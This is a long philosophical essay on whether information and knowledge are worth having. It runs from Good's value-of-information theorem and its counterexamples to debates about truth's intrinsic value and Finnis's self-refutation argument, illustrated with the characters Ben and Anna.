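Suppose Ben wants a particular armchair that has just arrived at one of two shops, and he has time to visit only one of them before they close. He thinks there is a 60% chance that the chair is at the near shop. Getting it there would be worth 10 to him, getting it at the far shop would be worth 8 because of the longer drive, and going to the wrong shop would be worth 0. If he has to choose now, the near shop has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the far shop 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so he drives to the near one.

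| What Ben can learn first | What he then does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Goes to the near shop | 6 |
| A tip that is right 55% of the time | Goes to the near shop whatever the tip | 6 |
| A tip that is right 80% of the time | Goes where the tip sends him | 7.36 |
| Where the chair is | Goes there | 9.2 |

If he can find out for certain which shop has the chair, he always gets it, and his expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Suppose instead that he can only ask a neighbour, who names the right shop 80% of the time wherever the chair is. The chance that the chair is at the near shop and she sends him there is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the chance that it is at the far shop and she sends him there is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The expected utility of following her advice is therefore 0.48 × 10 + 0.32 × 8 = 7.36.

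A neighbour who is right only 55% of the time is no use to Ben. When she names the far shop, the chance that the chair is there rises from 40% to about 45%. The far shop is then worth about 3.6 to him and the near shop about 5.5, so he still goes to the near shop. With these numbers, a tip has to be right more than about 65% of the time to change what he does, and a less accurate one makes him better informed without benefiting him.

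The theorem is about expectations, so it doesn't guarantee that Ben will be glad he asked. There is a 12% chance that the chair is at the near shop and the better neighbour wrongly sends him to the far one, in which case he would have done better to ignore her.

### Why free information cannot hurt in expectation

The proof compares choosing now, which commits Ben to one act whatever the signal would have been, with waiting, which lets him choose a different act for each signal. If he waits, he can still choose the same act every time if that is best. So for each signal, the act he picks after hearing it is at least as good, given that signal, as the act he would have picked without it. Waiting is therefore at least as good on average. He gains from it only if at least one possible signal would make him better off switching.

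Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with a government that wants to maximise total income in the United States. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. The second policy cannot yield less in total, because it does at least as well in every state.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- She maximises expected utility both before and after she gets the information.
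- She updates by conditionalization, which means that when she learns something, her new credence in each possibility is her old credence in it given what she has learned. She is also certain in advance that she will update and choose in this way.
- The information costs nothing, including time and lost opportunities.
- Getting it changes nothing except her beliefs and, through them, her choice. The chair doesn't move because Ben has asked about it, and he enjoys it just as much.
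- She will learn exactly one of a set of answers that cannot be true together, such as "it is at the near shop" and "it is at the far shop".

The information need not be conclusive. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to people who are uncertain even about what they have observed. The other assumptions exclude many ordinary situations.

### When it is better not to know

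The most common exception is when information isn't worth what it takes to get it. Certainty about the armchair raises Ben's expected utility by 3.2 and the better neighbour's tip raises it by 1.36, so if the effort of finding out lowered his utility by 2, he should seek certainty but not the tip. Ahmed and Salow point out that nobody should check a tax return with every accountant, or read everything on a subject before writing a paper about it.

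Information can also be harmful because of how other people respond to it. Suppose an insurer asks its customers for the results of any genetic tests they have had and charges more for bad ones. Ben hasn't been tested, so he can buy cover at the ordinary price. If he takes a free test and gets bad news, he can no longer get that price, so he may reasonably prefer to buy first. The theorem doesn't apply to this test because it requires that getting the information not remove any of his options, and the test could remove one.

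Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, has a stranger case in which the information itself is worthless and looking for it does the damage. Ben may take a black box or a white one, and before choosing he may look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor foresaw that he would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If she foresaw that he would not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. Ben thinks each equally likely. If he doesn't look, he takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If he does look, he will become confident that she foresaw it and will take the black box, which by his present lights is worth only 50 cents. So he should leave the window alone. (Schwarz assumes here that Ben judges acts only by what they would cause, and nothing Ben does now can change what is in the boxes.)

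A belief can help or harm the person who holds it without affecting any choice. The climber at the crevasse gains from her confidence even if the evidence is against her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Allan Hazlett that in some areas true beliefs are systematically worse for people than false ones. One of his examples is that people with an accurate sense of what others think of them tend to be more depressed than people with an inflated one. This correlation doesn't show that accuracy causes depression, since depression might instead make people less inclined to flatter themselves. But if accuracy does make people more depressed, Ben has a reason not to examine his good opinion of his singing voice.

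Unwelcome news works in a similar way. Suppose Ben could learn for free whether he will develop an untreatable illness. If knowing would change his plans, the theorem gives him some reason to find out, which he has to weigh against the dread. If nothing he could learn would change what he does, the information has no value to him as a guide to action, and even a little dread is enough reason not to find out. Information can also be unwelcome without being bad news. Schwarz imagines a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because he enjoys the suspense. If he learns who the villain is, he will prefer the biography, but he will enjoy it less than he would have enjoyed the novel.

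Richard Foley's defence of true belief, also reported in the encyclopedia, is that people will face situations they can't foresee, so it is a good policy to have as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible. This is sensible advice about truths whose use we can't yet judge, but it gives us much less reason to seek a truth that we already know will be useless and painful. The reader of the crime novel can safely assume that they will never need to know who the villain was.

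### People who dislike risk, and people who cannot see clearly

The remaining exceptions are more contested. They concern people who can get the information for free and do not mind having it. Ahmed and Salow discuss one that arises for people who do not maximise expected utility. A lottery will draw a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and a player faces each of the following pairs of gambles on separate occasions, with prizes in millions of dollars.

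| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, bold | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| First pair, cautious | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second pair, bold | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second pair, cautious | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people choose the bold gamble from the first pair and the cautious one from the second. In the first pair they will probably win nothing either way, so they try for the larger prize. In the second they can have a million for certain, and they don't want to risk it. This pattern, which the economist Maurice Allais made famous, violates expected utility theory, because the two pairs differ only in what they pay if the ticket is 12 or higher, and in that case the bold and cautious gambles in each pair pay the same.

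Suppose such a person can learn for free whether the ticket is 11 or lower. If it is higher, the two options in each pair pay the same, so her choice makes no difference. If it is 11 or lower, the two pairs become identical and she will make the same choice in both. If she would go for the five million, she can foresee that looking might lead her to take the gamble she now rejects in the second pair. If she would instead take the safe million, looking might likewise reverse her choice in the first pair. So in one of the two situations she would rather not look, and might even pay a dollar to avoid it.

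Some philosophers think this shows that her preferences are irrational, for much the same reason that others object to cyclic preferences. But several theories of rational choice, including Lara Buchak's, allow people to care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. Ahmed and Salow do not decide between the theories. They point out that a little learning always carries some risk of misleading a person, and that someone who weighs risk more heavily than expected utility theory allows may reasonably avoid that risk.

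Their other example is about imprecise perception. A clock has no numerals and a single hand that can point in sixty directions, and a person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she becomes about 67% confident that the number is even, though it is odd. Wherever the hand is, a glance misleads her in this way about whether the number is odd or even. Suppose she can buy bets on "odd" and "even" that cost 60 cents and pay $1. Before looking, she will refuse both, since each has a 50% chance of winning, but after looking she will buy the one that loses.

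One objection is that she could work out from what she has learned that the hand must be at 53, since only at 53 would she have learned exactly that. Ahmed and Salow answer that a person can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. Philosophers dispute this, and even if it is true, it gives Ben no reason to avoid clocks in general. He usually wants to know roughly what time it is, and he can learn that at a glance.

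### From useful knowledge to knowledge for its own sake

Ben therefore has a reason to find out the things that bear on his choices, as long as finding out doesn't take too much time, effort or money and has no bad side effects. Nearly everyone has a reason of this kind, because nearly everyone wants something and can choose between better and worse ways of getting it. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about what is morally right or owed to anyone. Linda Zagzebski makes a similar argument from a moral starting point. She says people ought to care whether the companies they buy from mistreat their workers, and need true beliefs about those companies to buy responsibly. But the argument works equally well from Ben's interest in an armchair. It does need the normative premise that people ought to take the means to their ends, which Ben already accepts when he plans his route.

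This falls well short of justifying Anna's goal. Knowing what killed the dinosaurs would not affect which shop Ben should visit or anything else he is likely to decide, so the answer is worth as little to him as the 55% tip. Anna wants to know anyway. If she valued knowledge only for its usefulness, she would have no more reason than Ben to keep reading once she was confident that the answer would not change anything she did.

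Even when the truth matters to a choice, the person choosing doesn't have to know it, because knowledge is only one way to make her actions fit the facts. Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing Good's advice with a principle that survives their counterexamples: a rational person will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. She can do this without learning the answer. If a computer can detect what a coin is made of, she can program it to place one bet if the coin is fair and another if it is weighted. Ben does something similar when he follows his satnav around a traffic jam he never hears about.

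Someone might reply that the most useful attitude to knowledge is to want it for its own sake, because nobody can know in advance which facts will matter, and a curious person will pick up many that a calculating one would miss. Knowledge would then be a goal that Ben has reason to *acquire*, much as Schmidtz's career-seeker has reason to find work he will come to love. This may be correct for some people, depending on how useful their curiosity would be and what they would give up for it. A little curiosity would probably serve Ben well, but a passion for the late Cretaceous would take up most of the evenings he now spends on the sofa, and he could get nearly all the practical benefit by asking Anna when something comes up.

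Kornblith claimed only this much for his argument. He concluded that the value of truth is instrumental. He said he would not be hostile to an account on which people are required to value truth for its own sake, but he could not see how to give such an account any substance.

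## Is truth worth knowing for its own sake, and which truths?

Unlike Kornblith, the American philosophers Alvin Goldman, William Alston and Michael Lynch think that truth is worth having for its own sake, and they support this view by appealing to human curiosity. Alston quotes Aristotle's remark that all people by nature desire to know, and adds that our species seems to have a built-in drive to find the truth about whatever makes us curious. Lynch points out that some people want to know whether very abstract mathematical conjectures are true, even though knowing might bring us no closer to anything else we want.

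According to Grimm, these philosophers use curiosity to answer a particular doubt. Most people readily accept that pleasure is worth having for its own sake, but a purely intellectual good can look like something philosophers have made up. If people want truth for itself as naturally as they want pleasure, the doubt seems weaker. At its simplest, the argument is this:

1. People are naturally curious about some questions, and want true answers to them for their own sake.
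2. So true answers to those questions are worth having for their own sake.

### From wanting to worth wanting

Anna fits the premise, and so do plenty of other people. The difficulty is the step to the conclusion. John Stuart Mill took a similar step about happiness when he wrote that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore objected that "desirable" means worth desiring, and that people can desire things that aren't. Many people naturally want revenge, or to be richer than their neighbours, but few of us conclude that these things are worth having for their own sake.

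So the argument needs another premise. A Humean could say that whatever a person wants for its own sake is worth pursuing for that person. Anna would then have a reason to find out about the dinosaurs, but we would have learned little beyond the fact that she is curious, and it wouldn't follow that Ben has a reason too.

Ram Neta, whom Grimm quotes, makes a stronger claim. He thinks that for inquisitive creatures like us, knowledge is part of well-being, as health, friendship and love are. Someone who never found anything out would be missing something even if he didn't mind, as a contented hermit may be missing friendship. This could apply to Ben if what matters is that human beings in general are inquisitive, but it may not if what matters is how inquisitive each person is. Neta's claim also needs some defence, because vengefulness is part of human nature too, and we would not normally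 say that a person's life goes better each time he takes revenge.

Curiosity might instead be evidence that knowledge is valuable, just as a dish is probably good if nearly everyone who tries it wants more. But Goldman allows that curiosity may have arisen because it was useful for survival. He rightly points out that people still want the truth for its own sake, but if that desire arose because it aided survival, Street's debunking argument can be raised against treating it as evidence of value.

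Lynch also argues, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, that caring about truth for its own sake is part of intellectual integrity, which is an essential part of a flourishing life. This relies on a view about what a good life contains, and Ben, who seems to be doing well, is a reason to doubt that view. The argument also supports *caring* about truth more directly than it supports knowing any particular truth, since a person could have perfect intellectual integrity and know very little.

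### Moore and Ross

Other philosophers defend the value of knowledge without inferring it from what people want. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross defended his claim that knowledge is good in itself by asking his readers to compare two universes. Both contain the same amount of virtue and of pleasure, and pleasure goes to the virtuous to the same extent in both. But the people in one understand the nature and laws of their universe far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this universe is better.

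Moore had used a similar test in *Principia Ethica* (1903), asking what value a thing would have if it existed alone. Knowledge has little value by this test. But he also thought that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, and that knowledge adds enormously to the best things in life. For example, loving a friend who really has the qualities you admire is much better than having the same feelings about someone you have imagined. So Moore does not support Anna's goal directly. If he is right, knowing what killed the dinosaurs is worth something only as part of a larger good, such as appreciating the history of life on Earth.

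Ross's comparison is better than the argument from curiosity in that it holds pleasure fixed. But pleasure is hard to hold fixed in imagination. People who understand the laws of nature can build better hospitals, and a reader may prefer their universe for that reason. Even a reader who sets this aside may be discovering only what she herself values. Ben could consider both universes carefully and find neither better.

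Ross has no further argument to offer him. Jonathan Kvanvig has suggested that we should expect this, and that having nothing informative to say in favour of a thing is a sign that we value it for itself. That seems right as a point about valuing, but a man who loves counting blades of grass would have nothing more to say either. (John Finnis tries to do better by arguing that anyone who denies the value of knowledge refutes himself.)

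### Stich's denial

Alston thought it was nearly a truism that truth is a good feature of a belief. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich argued that it stops looking like one when we ask what makes a belief true. His argument is roughly this:

1. A belief is a state of someone's brain, and it can be true only because something pairs that state with a condition in the world, its truth-condition.
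2. There are many possible ways of pairing brain states with conditions. The one we use in calling beliefs true is the one that fits our intuitions, which we probably owe to our culture and our evolution.
3. On a different pairing, the same brain state would have a different condition. Call a belief true\* if that other condition holds.
4. Unless there is something special about our usual pairing, we have no reason to want beliefs that are true rather than true\*.

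Suppose Anna believes that all the dinosaurs are dead. Biologists classify birds as dinosaurs because birds descend from them. If her word "dinosaur" refers to the whole biological group, perhaps because of how people came to use the word, her belief is false. If it refers to whatever fits her mental picture of something huge and scaly, her belief is true. One of these ways of assigning reference is the usual one, which determines whether her belief is true, and the other determines whether it is true\*. Stich would ask why Anna should care whether her belief is true or true\*.

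She can answer that she was never interested in pairings. She wants to know what killed the dinosaurs, a question about asteroids and volcanoes, not her brain. If she learns that birds count as dinosaurs, she will probably want to know why the birds survived and why the others did not.

Stich's argument may also prove too much. Ben's desire for comfort is a brain state too, and something must pair it with the condition that would satisfy it. If Anna has no reason to prefer truth to truth\*, it is hard to see why Ben should prefer getting what he wants to getting what he wants\*. Stich could reply that Ben cares about comfort itself and not about satisfying a desire, but Anna has just given the same kind of answer about dinosaurs. I think Stich gives us a reason to think the value of truth needs a defence, but no reason to think it lacks one.

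### Truths nobody wants

Anna does not care how many motes of dust are on her desk or, to take one of Goldman's examples, who is 323rd in the telephone directory for Wichita, Kansas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who measures every grain of sand on a beach, and another who memorises a foreign phone book although she cannot work a telephone. Both acquire many true beliefs but seem to be wasting their time. If truth is worth having for its own sake, it is hard to see why their efforts would be a waste. Appealing to curiosity doesn't show that these truths are worth knowing, because nobody is curious about them without some special reason.

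Lynch accepts this consequence and holds, as Paul Horwich and Kvanvig also do, that every truth has some final value. On this view, we needn't count the dust because the value of knowing such a thing is easily outweighed by the better things we nearly always have to do. The encyclopedia compares this with helping the poor, which is good even when you ought to be saving a drowning child instead.

The comparison is imperfect, because the value of helping the poor is obvious once nobody is drowning. Suppose Anna is waiting for the kettle to boil, and someone offers to tell her the 323rd name in the directory. She has nothing else to do and would lose nothing by listening. Lynch must say that she has a reason to listen, though perhaps a very small one, but many people would say that she has none.

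Millar (2011), in *Why Knowledge Matters*, criticises how Lynch states his view. Lynch first said that it is good, other things being equal, to believe all and only truths, which nobody could do. He later limited this to the propositions a person might consider, but Millar finds no plausible reading of that version either. Millar accepts the much weaker claim that if you are going to have an opinion about whether something is so, it is good for that opinion to be true.

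Ross's remarks about trivial facts fit this weaker claim too. He thought that an isolated fact, such as how many storeys a building has, is worth knowing much less than a general principle, but that it is still better to be right than wrong about such a fact. This compares a true opinion with a false one, so it does not show that a true opinion is better than none. Even Ben might prefer any view he has about the dust on Anna's desk to be correct, and he could act on this preference for the rest of his life without finding anything out.

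Goldman and Alston instead restrict the claim. Goldman limits final value to truths on topics of interest, and Alston limits it to "matters that are of interest or importance to us." Alston had earlier described the goal of thought as having as many truths and as few falsehoods as possible in a large body of beliefs, though he called that description rough.

### Grimm's dilemma

Goldman called the restriction a slight revision, but Grimm argues that it causes serious trouble for a theory of justified belief that Goldman, Alston and Lynch share. On that theory, whether a belief is justified depends on how well it serves whatever has final value from an intellectual point of view.

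Suppose Anna is putting off some work. She glances over her desk, half counts the motes, and decides that there are eighteen. Even if she happens to be right, her belief is not justified, because she was more or less guessing. The theory has to explain what is wrong with it, and there are two ways it could go:

- If only interesting or important truths have final value, then there was nothing of value for Anna's belief to serve, so the theory can't explain why guessing was a bad way to form it.
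- If every truth has final value, then the theory can explain this, but it also implies that the number of motes on a desk is worth knowing for its own sake, which Grimm finds deeply implausible.

Someone might reply that Anna could not have formed a belief about the dust unless she cared about it to some extent. Grimm answers that she cared about getting out of work. Her interest was practical, while the theory requires a value that comes from curiosity.

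Goldman and Alston might do better to judge Anna's method. Half counting things is a bad habit, and it will lead her into error on questions that do matter. But someone could be careless only about dust, and her belief about the dust would still be unjustified.

Ernest Sosa avoids the dilemma by pointing out that people can judge how well something serves a goal without valuing the goal. A woman who hates guns can still recognise a good shot. In the same way, we can judge beliefs by how well they serve the goal of truth and leave open whether truth is worth having. This deals with the dust, but it doesn't help Anna defend her goal, since being able to judge marksmanship doesn't give anyone a reason to take up shooting.

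Grimm thinks Sosa has left something out, because calling a belief unjustified seems to imply that the believer should reconsider it, whether or not she cares about truth. He explains this by saying that people depend on one another for information and so have a moral obligation to be good sources of it. Anna can't use that explanation if she wants to avoid moral premises, but she may not need it. The dilemma is a problem for those who explain justified belief by the final value of truth, and a person can reject that explanation and still think some truths are worth knowing for their own sake.

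### Counting truths and measuring them

In a well-known version of the problem of trivial truths, an inquirer chooses between two doors. Behind one is the distance in millimetres between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Any sensible inquirer would open the second door. Since there is one truth behind each, the argument goes, she must want something besides truth, such as importance.

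In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor remarks that the argument seems so obviously sound that people rarely spell it out. He thinks it relies on a mistake about how to measure knowledge. Two doors with one truth behind each can hide different amounts of truth, just as two shelves with one book each can hold different amounts of reading. Perhaps the inquirer picks the stars because there is more truth there. She would then want only truth and still have no interest in the sand.

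Counting truths is a poor way to measure knowledge. If Anna learns that one grain of sand is four millimetres from a second and three from a third, it is unclear whether she has learned one truth or two. Treanor prefers a measure based on similarity. Roughly, a person knows more the more closely her picture of the world resembles the world. Learning how stars form improves her picture of every star, while learning the distance between two grains hardly changes her picture at all.

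This is a good reply to the argument about the doors, but it depends on finding the right measure. We might try measuring a truth by how many possibilities it rules out. Suppose Anna thinks the distance could be any of 1,000 equally likely values, and that any of four equally likely theories of star formation could be right. Learning the distance would rule out 999 possibilities in 1,000, and learning the right theory would rule out only three in four. By this measure there is more truth behind the door with the sand.

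Measuring truth by similarity to the world gives a more welcome answer, but only if we already treat the stars as a larger part of the picture than the sand. Two pictures can resemble the world in different respects, and we have to decide which respects count for more. If we weight them so that the important truths come out larger, we have put importance into the measure. A whole telephone directory is also a problem for Treanor's reply, because it contains a lot of truth on most measures, yet people don't want to memorise one.

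Pritchard (2021), in *In Defence of Veritism*, also thinks that truth is the only basic good from a purely intellectual point of view, but he does not rely on measuring it. He says that someone who cares about truth will choose the stars *because* she cares about truth. Loving truth means wanting to understand the nature of things, and some truths help with this more than others. It doesn't mean collecting as many truths as possible, so she won't abandon a difficult investigation to count blades of grass. On Pritchard's view, an important truth will usually lead to more truths than a trivial one, but it doesn't have to.

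He admits that nobody is likely to make the idea of a better grip precise. Instead he asks us to start with an intellectually virtuous inquirer, who loves truth for its own sake, and to work out what is intellectually good from what she would pursue. We have some independent idea of what she is like, such as that she is careful and wants her beliefs to be accurate. But she could have these traits and still devote herself to studying dust. If we add that she prefers deep truths to shallow ones, we have used a standard of depth to describe her, so we can't also derive that standard from her. The metaphysician Theodore Sider thinks that matching the real divisions in nature is itself a basic intellectual value. If he is right, truth is not the only basic intellectual value, and a preference for the stars may reflect this second one.

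Pritchard also distinguishes between what is good from an intellectual point of view and what is good without qualification. A big fly is big for a fly, but it is not a big thing. Similarly, truth could be the basic good by which we judge inquiry even if inquiry is not worth anyone's time, so Ben can accept Pritchard's whole defence and still decline to inquire.

### Where does importance come from?

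If only some truths are worth knowing for their own sake, then Anna's goal has to be something like knowing *important* truths, and she needs a standard of importance. "Interest or importance" combines two different standards, since people are interested in celebrity divorces and bored by some very important facts. The table shows how much depends on which standard she chooses.

| What makes a truth worth knowing | The cause of the extinction | The number of motes on the desk |
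|---|---|---|
| Someone is curious about it | Worth knowing for Anna, but not for Ben | Worth knowing for anyone who happens to wonder |
| It is useful | Worth little to most people | Worth something to a person testing a new way to keep dust down |
| It explains a great deal | Worth knowing for anyone, if explanation matters to everyone | Worth almost nothing |
| It concerns something valuable in itself | Depends on what is valuable | Depends on what is valuable |

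If curiosity determines which truths are worth knowing, Anna's goal is justified, but so is the goal of a man who is fascinated by dust. She can't tell him that he is wasting his life on trivia, because his interest makes the facts about dust important for him. If usefulness is the standard instead, we return to Kornblith's argument and no longer value knowledge for its own sake.

Explanatory power looks more promising, because it seems to depend on the facts and not on anyone's tastes. The cause of the extinction explains why large mammals could later flourish, and so partly explains how people came to exist. But Ben can accept that a fact explains a great deal and still ask why he should want to know it. A realist will say that such facts are worth knowing whatever Ben wants, while a Humean will say that they are worth knowing for people who care about explanation. Restricting the goal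 to important truths therefore brings back the dispute about whether anything is worth wanting regardless of what people want.

Grimm suspects that Goldman and Alston face a problem even harder than his dilemma, which is to say which questions are important from a purely intellectual point of view. Philosophers often speak of such questions, but he does not know how they would begin to identify them. For example, it is hard to say whether "Do you have a hand?" is an important question.

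### Is knowledge better than true belief?

Most of these arguments are about having true beliefs, but Anna wants to *know* what killed the dinosaurs. Plato, in his example of the road to Larissa, preferred knowledge to true belief because it is more stable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that stability can't be the whole explanation of why knowledge is better, since a dogmatist may hold an unsupported belief more firmly than most people hold the things they know.

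Millar adds that someone trying to find something out needs to be able to tell when she has succeeded. If he wonders whether his keys are on the telephone table, then looks and sees them there, he knows that the question is settled. But suppose a hypnotist has given Anna an unshakeable belief that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Her belief is stable and may be true, but it gives her no way of telling that she has found the answer. Millar concludes that only knowledge fully satisfies a concern for the truth.

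Pritchard agrees that inquirers want knowledge, but he denies that this gives them an aim beyond truth. He thinks they want knowledge to make sure they have the truth, much as a chef tastes her food to make sure it is delicious. Whether or not he is right, Anna has good reason not to settle for a lucky guess on any question she cares about.

For Millar, knowledge has this value only for someone who already cares about the question, so it gives Ben no reason to find out about the dinosaurs. Millar leaves open whether there are things everyone has reason to know. If there are, he thinks they matter because of what they are about, not simply because knowing them is knowledge.

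## Does denying that knowledge is worth having refute itself?

Ross had no further argument for a reader who compared his two universes and found neither better. The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis agrees that nobody can prove that knowledge is good. But he argues that nobody can coherently deny it either, because anyone who seriously says that knowledge is not worth having is thereby committed to believing that it is.

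### Knowledge as a basic good

Finnis's theory of natural law starts from basic goods, which give people reasons to act that don't depend on any further reason. *The Conceptions of Self-Evidence in the Finnis Reconstruction of Natural Law* (Lee, 2020) lists them as life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. By "knowledge" Finnis means knowledge that someone wants for its own sake, as Anna does.

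Finnis thinks the value of knowledge is self-evident, though only to people with the right experience. A newborn baby cannot see it, but someone who has asked questions, found that some have answers, and noticed that there are always more to ask can see, without inferring it from anything else, that it is better to be well informed than muddled. Unlike Goldman and Alston, Finnis does not appeal to curiosity as evidence, because he agrees with Moore that people's desire for a thing does not make it desirable.

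Finnis does not regard this as a moral claim. He thinks people grasp the basic goods first, and that morality comes in when they have to decide how to pursue them reasonably. A man who lies to protect a friend's reputation acts for the sake of friendship, a basic good, even if he acts wrongly. So if Finnis is right, Anna can defend her goal without a moral premise.

His claim is also fairly modest. He does not think that all truths are equally worth knowing, or that knowledge matters more than the other goods, and he allows that a person might do better to spend the rest of his life on something else. Ben could agree with all of this and still spend every evening playing cards with his friends, but he couldn't say that Anna's reading was pointless.

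Finnis admits that appeals to self-evidence sound suspicious. He replies that all inquiry relies on principles that nobody can prove without assuming them, such as the rules of logic, or the rule that we should prefer simple theories that predict well. Lee argues that Finnis confuses two incompatible conceptions of self-evidence, one from Aristotle and the medieval logicians and the other from modern mathematics, and that he cannot consistently hold either. Even if Finnis can answer this, his comparison with the principles of inquiry has a limit. By his own account, people who defy those principles disqualify themselves from the pursuit of knowledge, which would matter a great deal to Anna but hardly at all to Ben.

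### How a statement can refute itself

To show that denying the value of knowledge is self-defeating, Finnis uses an analysis of self-refutation that J. L. Mackie published in 1964. (This is the same Mackie who later argued that objective values are too queer to believe in.) Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, explains Mackie's distinctions with examples like these:

| Kind of self-refutation | Example | What goes wrong | Could it be true? |
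|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Shouting "I am not shouting" | The way he says it makes it false | Yes, if he writes it down instead |
| Absolute, involving knowledge | "John knows that John knows nothing" | If he knows it, then it is true, so he knows nothing, including this | No, though John may in fact know nothing |
| Absolute, involving truth | "There are no truths" | If there were none, it would be true that there were none | No |
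| Operational | "I believe nothing" | Asserting anything seriously commits the speaker to believing it | Yes, but nobody can coherently assert it of himself |

Finnis's argument relies on operational self-refutation. Suppose Ben sincerely says, "I believe nothing." On Mackie's account, anyone who coherently asserts something is committed to asserting that he believes it. Ben is therefore committed to "I believe that I believe nothing", and so to having at least one belief, which contradicts his claim. The same would be true if he wrote it down, because any way of asserting it carries this commitment. "I do not exist" fails in a similar way, since an assertion requires someone to make it.

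Finnis says that operationally self-refuting claims are inevitably false. Brandon points out that this is too strong, because asserting such a claim is what makes it false. Descartes could never coherently assert that he was not thinking, but since he died in 1650, other people can now truly say that he is not thinking.

### Finnis's argument line by line

Finnis made his argument in a 1977 essay honouring the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart had explained law and morality in terms of survival, an aim he thought we could safely attribute to everyone. He had suggested that people might reasonably reject the older view that the human good also includes developing the mind. Finnis wanted to show that they could not reasonably reject it. In the table, *p* stands for anything a person might assert and T stands for "truth is a good worth pursuing or knowing".

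| Line | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If I assert *p*, I am committed to "I assert *p*" | Premise |
| 2 | If I assert *p*, I am committed to whatever "I assert *p*" entails | Premise |
| 3 | "I assert *p*" entails "I believe *p*" | Premise |
| 4 | "I assert *p*" entails "I believe *p* is worth asserting" | Premise |
| 5 | "I assert *p*" entails "I believe *p* is worth asserting because it is true" | Premise |
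| 6 | "I assert *p*" entails "I believe T" | Premise |
| 7 | If I assert that T is false, I am committed to "I assert that T is false" | From 1 |
| 8 | If I assert that T is false, I am committed to "I believe that T is false" | From 2 and 3 |
| 9 | If I assert that T is false, I am committed to "I believe T" | From 2 and 6 |
| 10 | So if I assert that T is false, I am committed to having contradictory beliefs | From 8 and 9 |

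The argument is valid once we correct some of the cross-references in Finnis's version, which derives line 7 from line 3. But several lines are unnecessary. Brandon notes that the conclusion doesn't depend on lines 1 and 7. Finnis says he includes lines 4 and 5 only to prepare for line 6, but line 6 doesn't follow from them, and nothing later uses them. The conclusion therefore rests on lines 2, 3 and 6, and only line 6 mentions the value of truth.

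Brandon grants lines 4 and 5 for serious assertion. It would be odd for Ben to say, "The chair is at the near shop, but that isn't worth saying." People do say things merely to fill a silence, but someone arguing with Finnis about the value of truth is making serious assertions.

### Some truths or all of them?

Brandon's main objection is that "truth is worth knowing" leaves open how many truths are worth knowing. Suppose Ben seriously tells Anna that it isn't worth finding out what killed the dinosaurs, and wants her to accept this because it is true. He must then think that at least one truth is worth knowing, namely the one he has just told her. It doesn't follow that he thinks every truth is worth knowing, or that he has any interest in the dinosaurs.

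Lines 4 and 5 make it plausible that an asserter must care about some truths, but Finnis needs more than that. Elsewhere in his essay he says that believing any claim when it is true is better than believing it when it is false, and better than denying it when it is true. Brandon replies that Finnis gives no reason to think everyone who asserts something is committed to this. He allows that if Ben cares whether his remark about the dinosaurs is true, he should presumably also care about claims that follow from it and claims that would prove it, but these are unlikely to include every truth. Finnis could define "serious assertion" so that it involves caring about all truths, but then Ben could reasonably say that he has never made one.

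Even if Finnis were right about every claim, his principle would have the same limit as Ross's remark about trivial facts. It implies that a true opinion is better than a false one, but not that it is better than having no opinion. Ben could therefore accept the principle and still not think about the dinosaurs.

The argument also fails to distinguish wanting a truth from wanting it for its own sake. Ben might say that the dinosaurs aren't worth studying only because he hopes Anna will stop talking about them, but he still presents his remark as true. Similarly, someone who asks for a sharp knife wants it to be sharp, but usually because he has something to cut. So Ben can coherently assert that no truth is worth knowing for its own sake, as long as he thinks some truths are useful.

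If lines 4 and 5 are correct, he can't coherently assert that no truth is worth knowing in any way. But hardly anyone holds that view. Brandon, writing for philosophers of education, remarks that in practice nobody has ever denied that some truths matter.

### Silence and indifference

Finnis accepts that sceptics can avoid contradicting themselves by asserting nothing, but he adds that being rational requires more than being coherent. He also counts a private conclusion as an assertion, so a silent sceptic would have to avoid concluding, even in his own mind, that knowledge is not worth having.

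This would be hard for a philosopher but easy for Ben, who lies on the sofa because it is comfortable and has never needed a theory about the value of knowledge. The self-refutation argument works only against people who deny that knowledge is worth having, so it has no force against people who are not interested in the question.

According to Finnis, sceptics who contradict themselves exclude themselves from the debate, which should persuade them to stop doubting. But as Matthew Kramer notes at the start of his critique of the argument, *What Good is Truth?* (1992), Finnis concedes that their exclusion does not by itself establish that knowledge is good.

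Stern (2017), in *Silencing the Sceptic?*, thinks that arguments of this kind can even make scepticism more troubling. Suppose that to doubt anything a person must take herself to be weighing reasons, and that to weigh reasons she must take herself to be free. She then can't coherently doubt that she is free. But she might still be unfree, and then she would be unable even to think the truth about herself. Stern quotes the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who said that he might find it indispensable to have $500 in the bank to cover his cheques, but that this had never affected his balance. In the same way, it could be true that knowledge is worth nothing, although nobody could coherently say so.

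Finnis could claim that assertion requires truth to actually be valuable, not just that people who assert things believe it is. Stern argues that such a claim would make the self-contradiction unnecessary. If nobody could assert anything unless truth were valuable, then the fact that people assert things would show that it is. But it is much harder to see why assertion should require truth to be valuable than why it should involve believing that it is.

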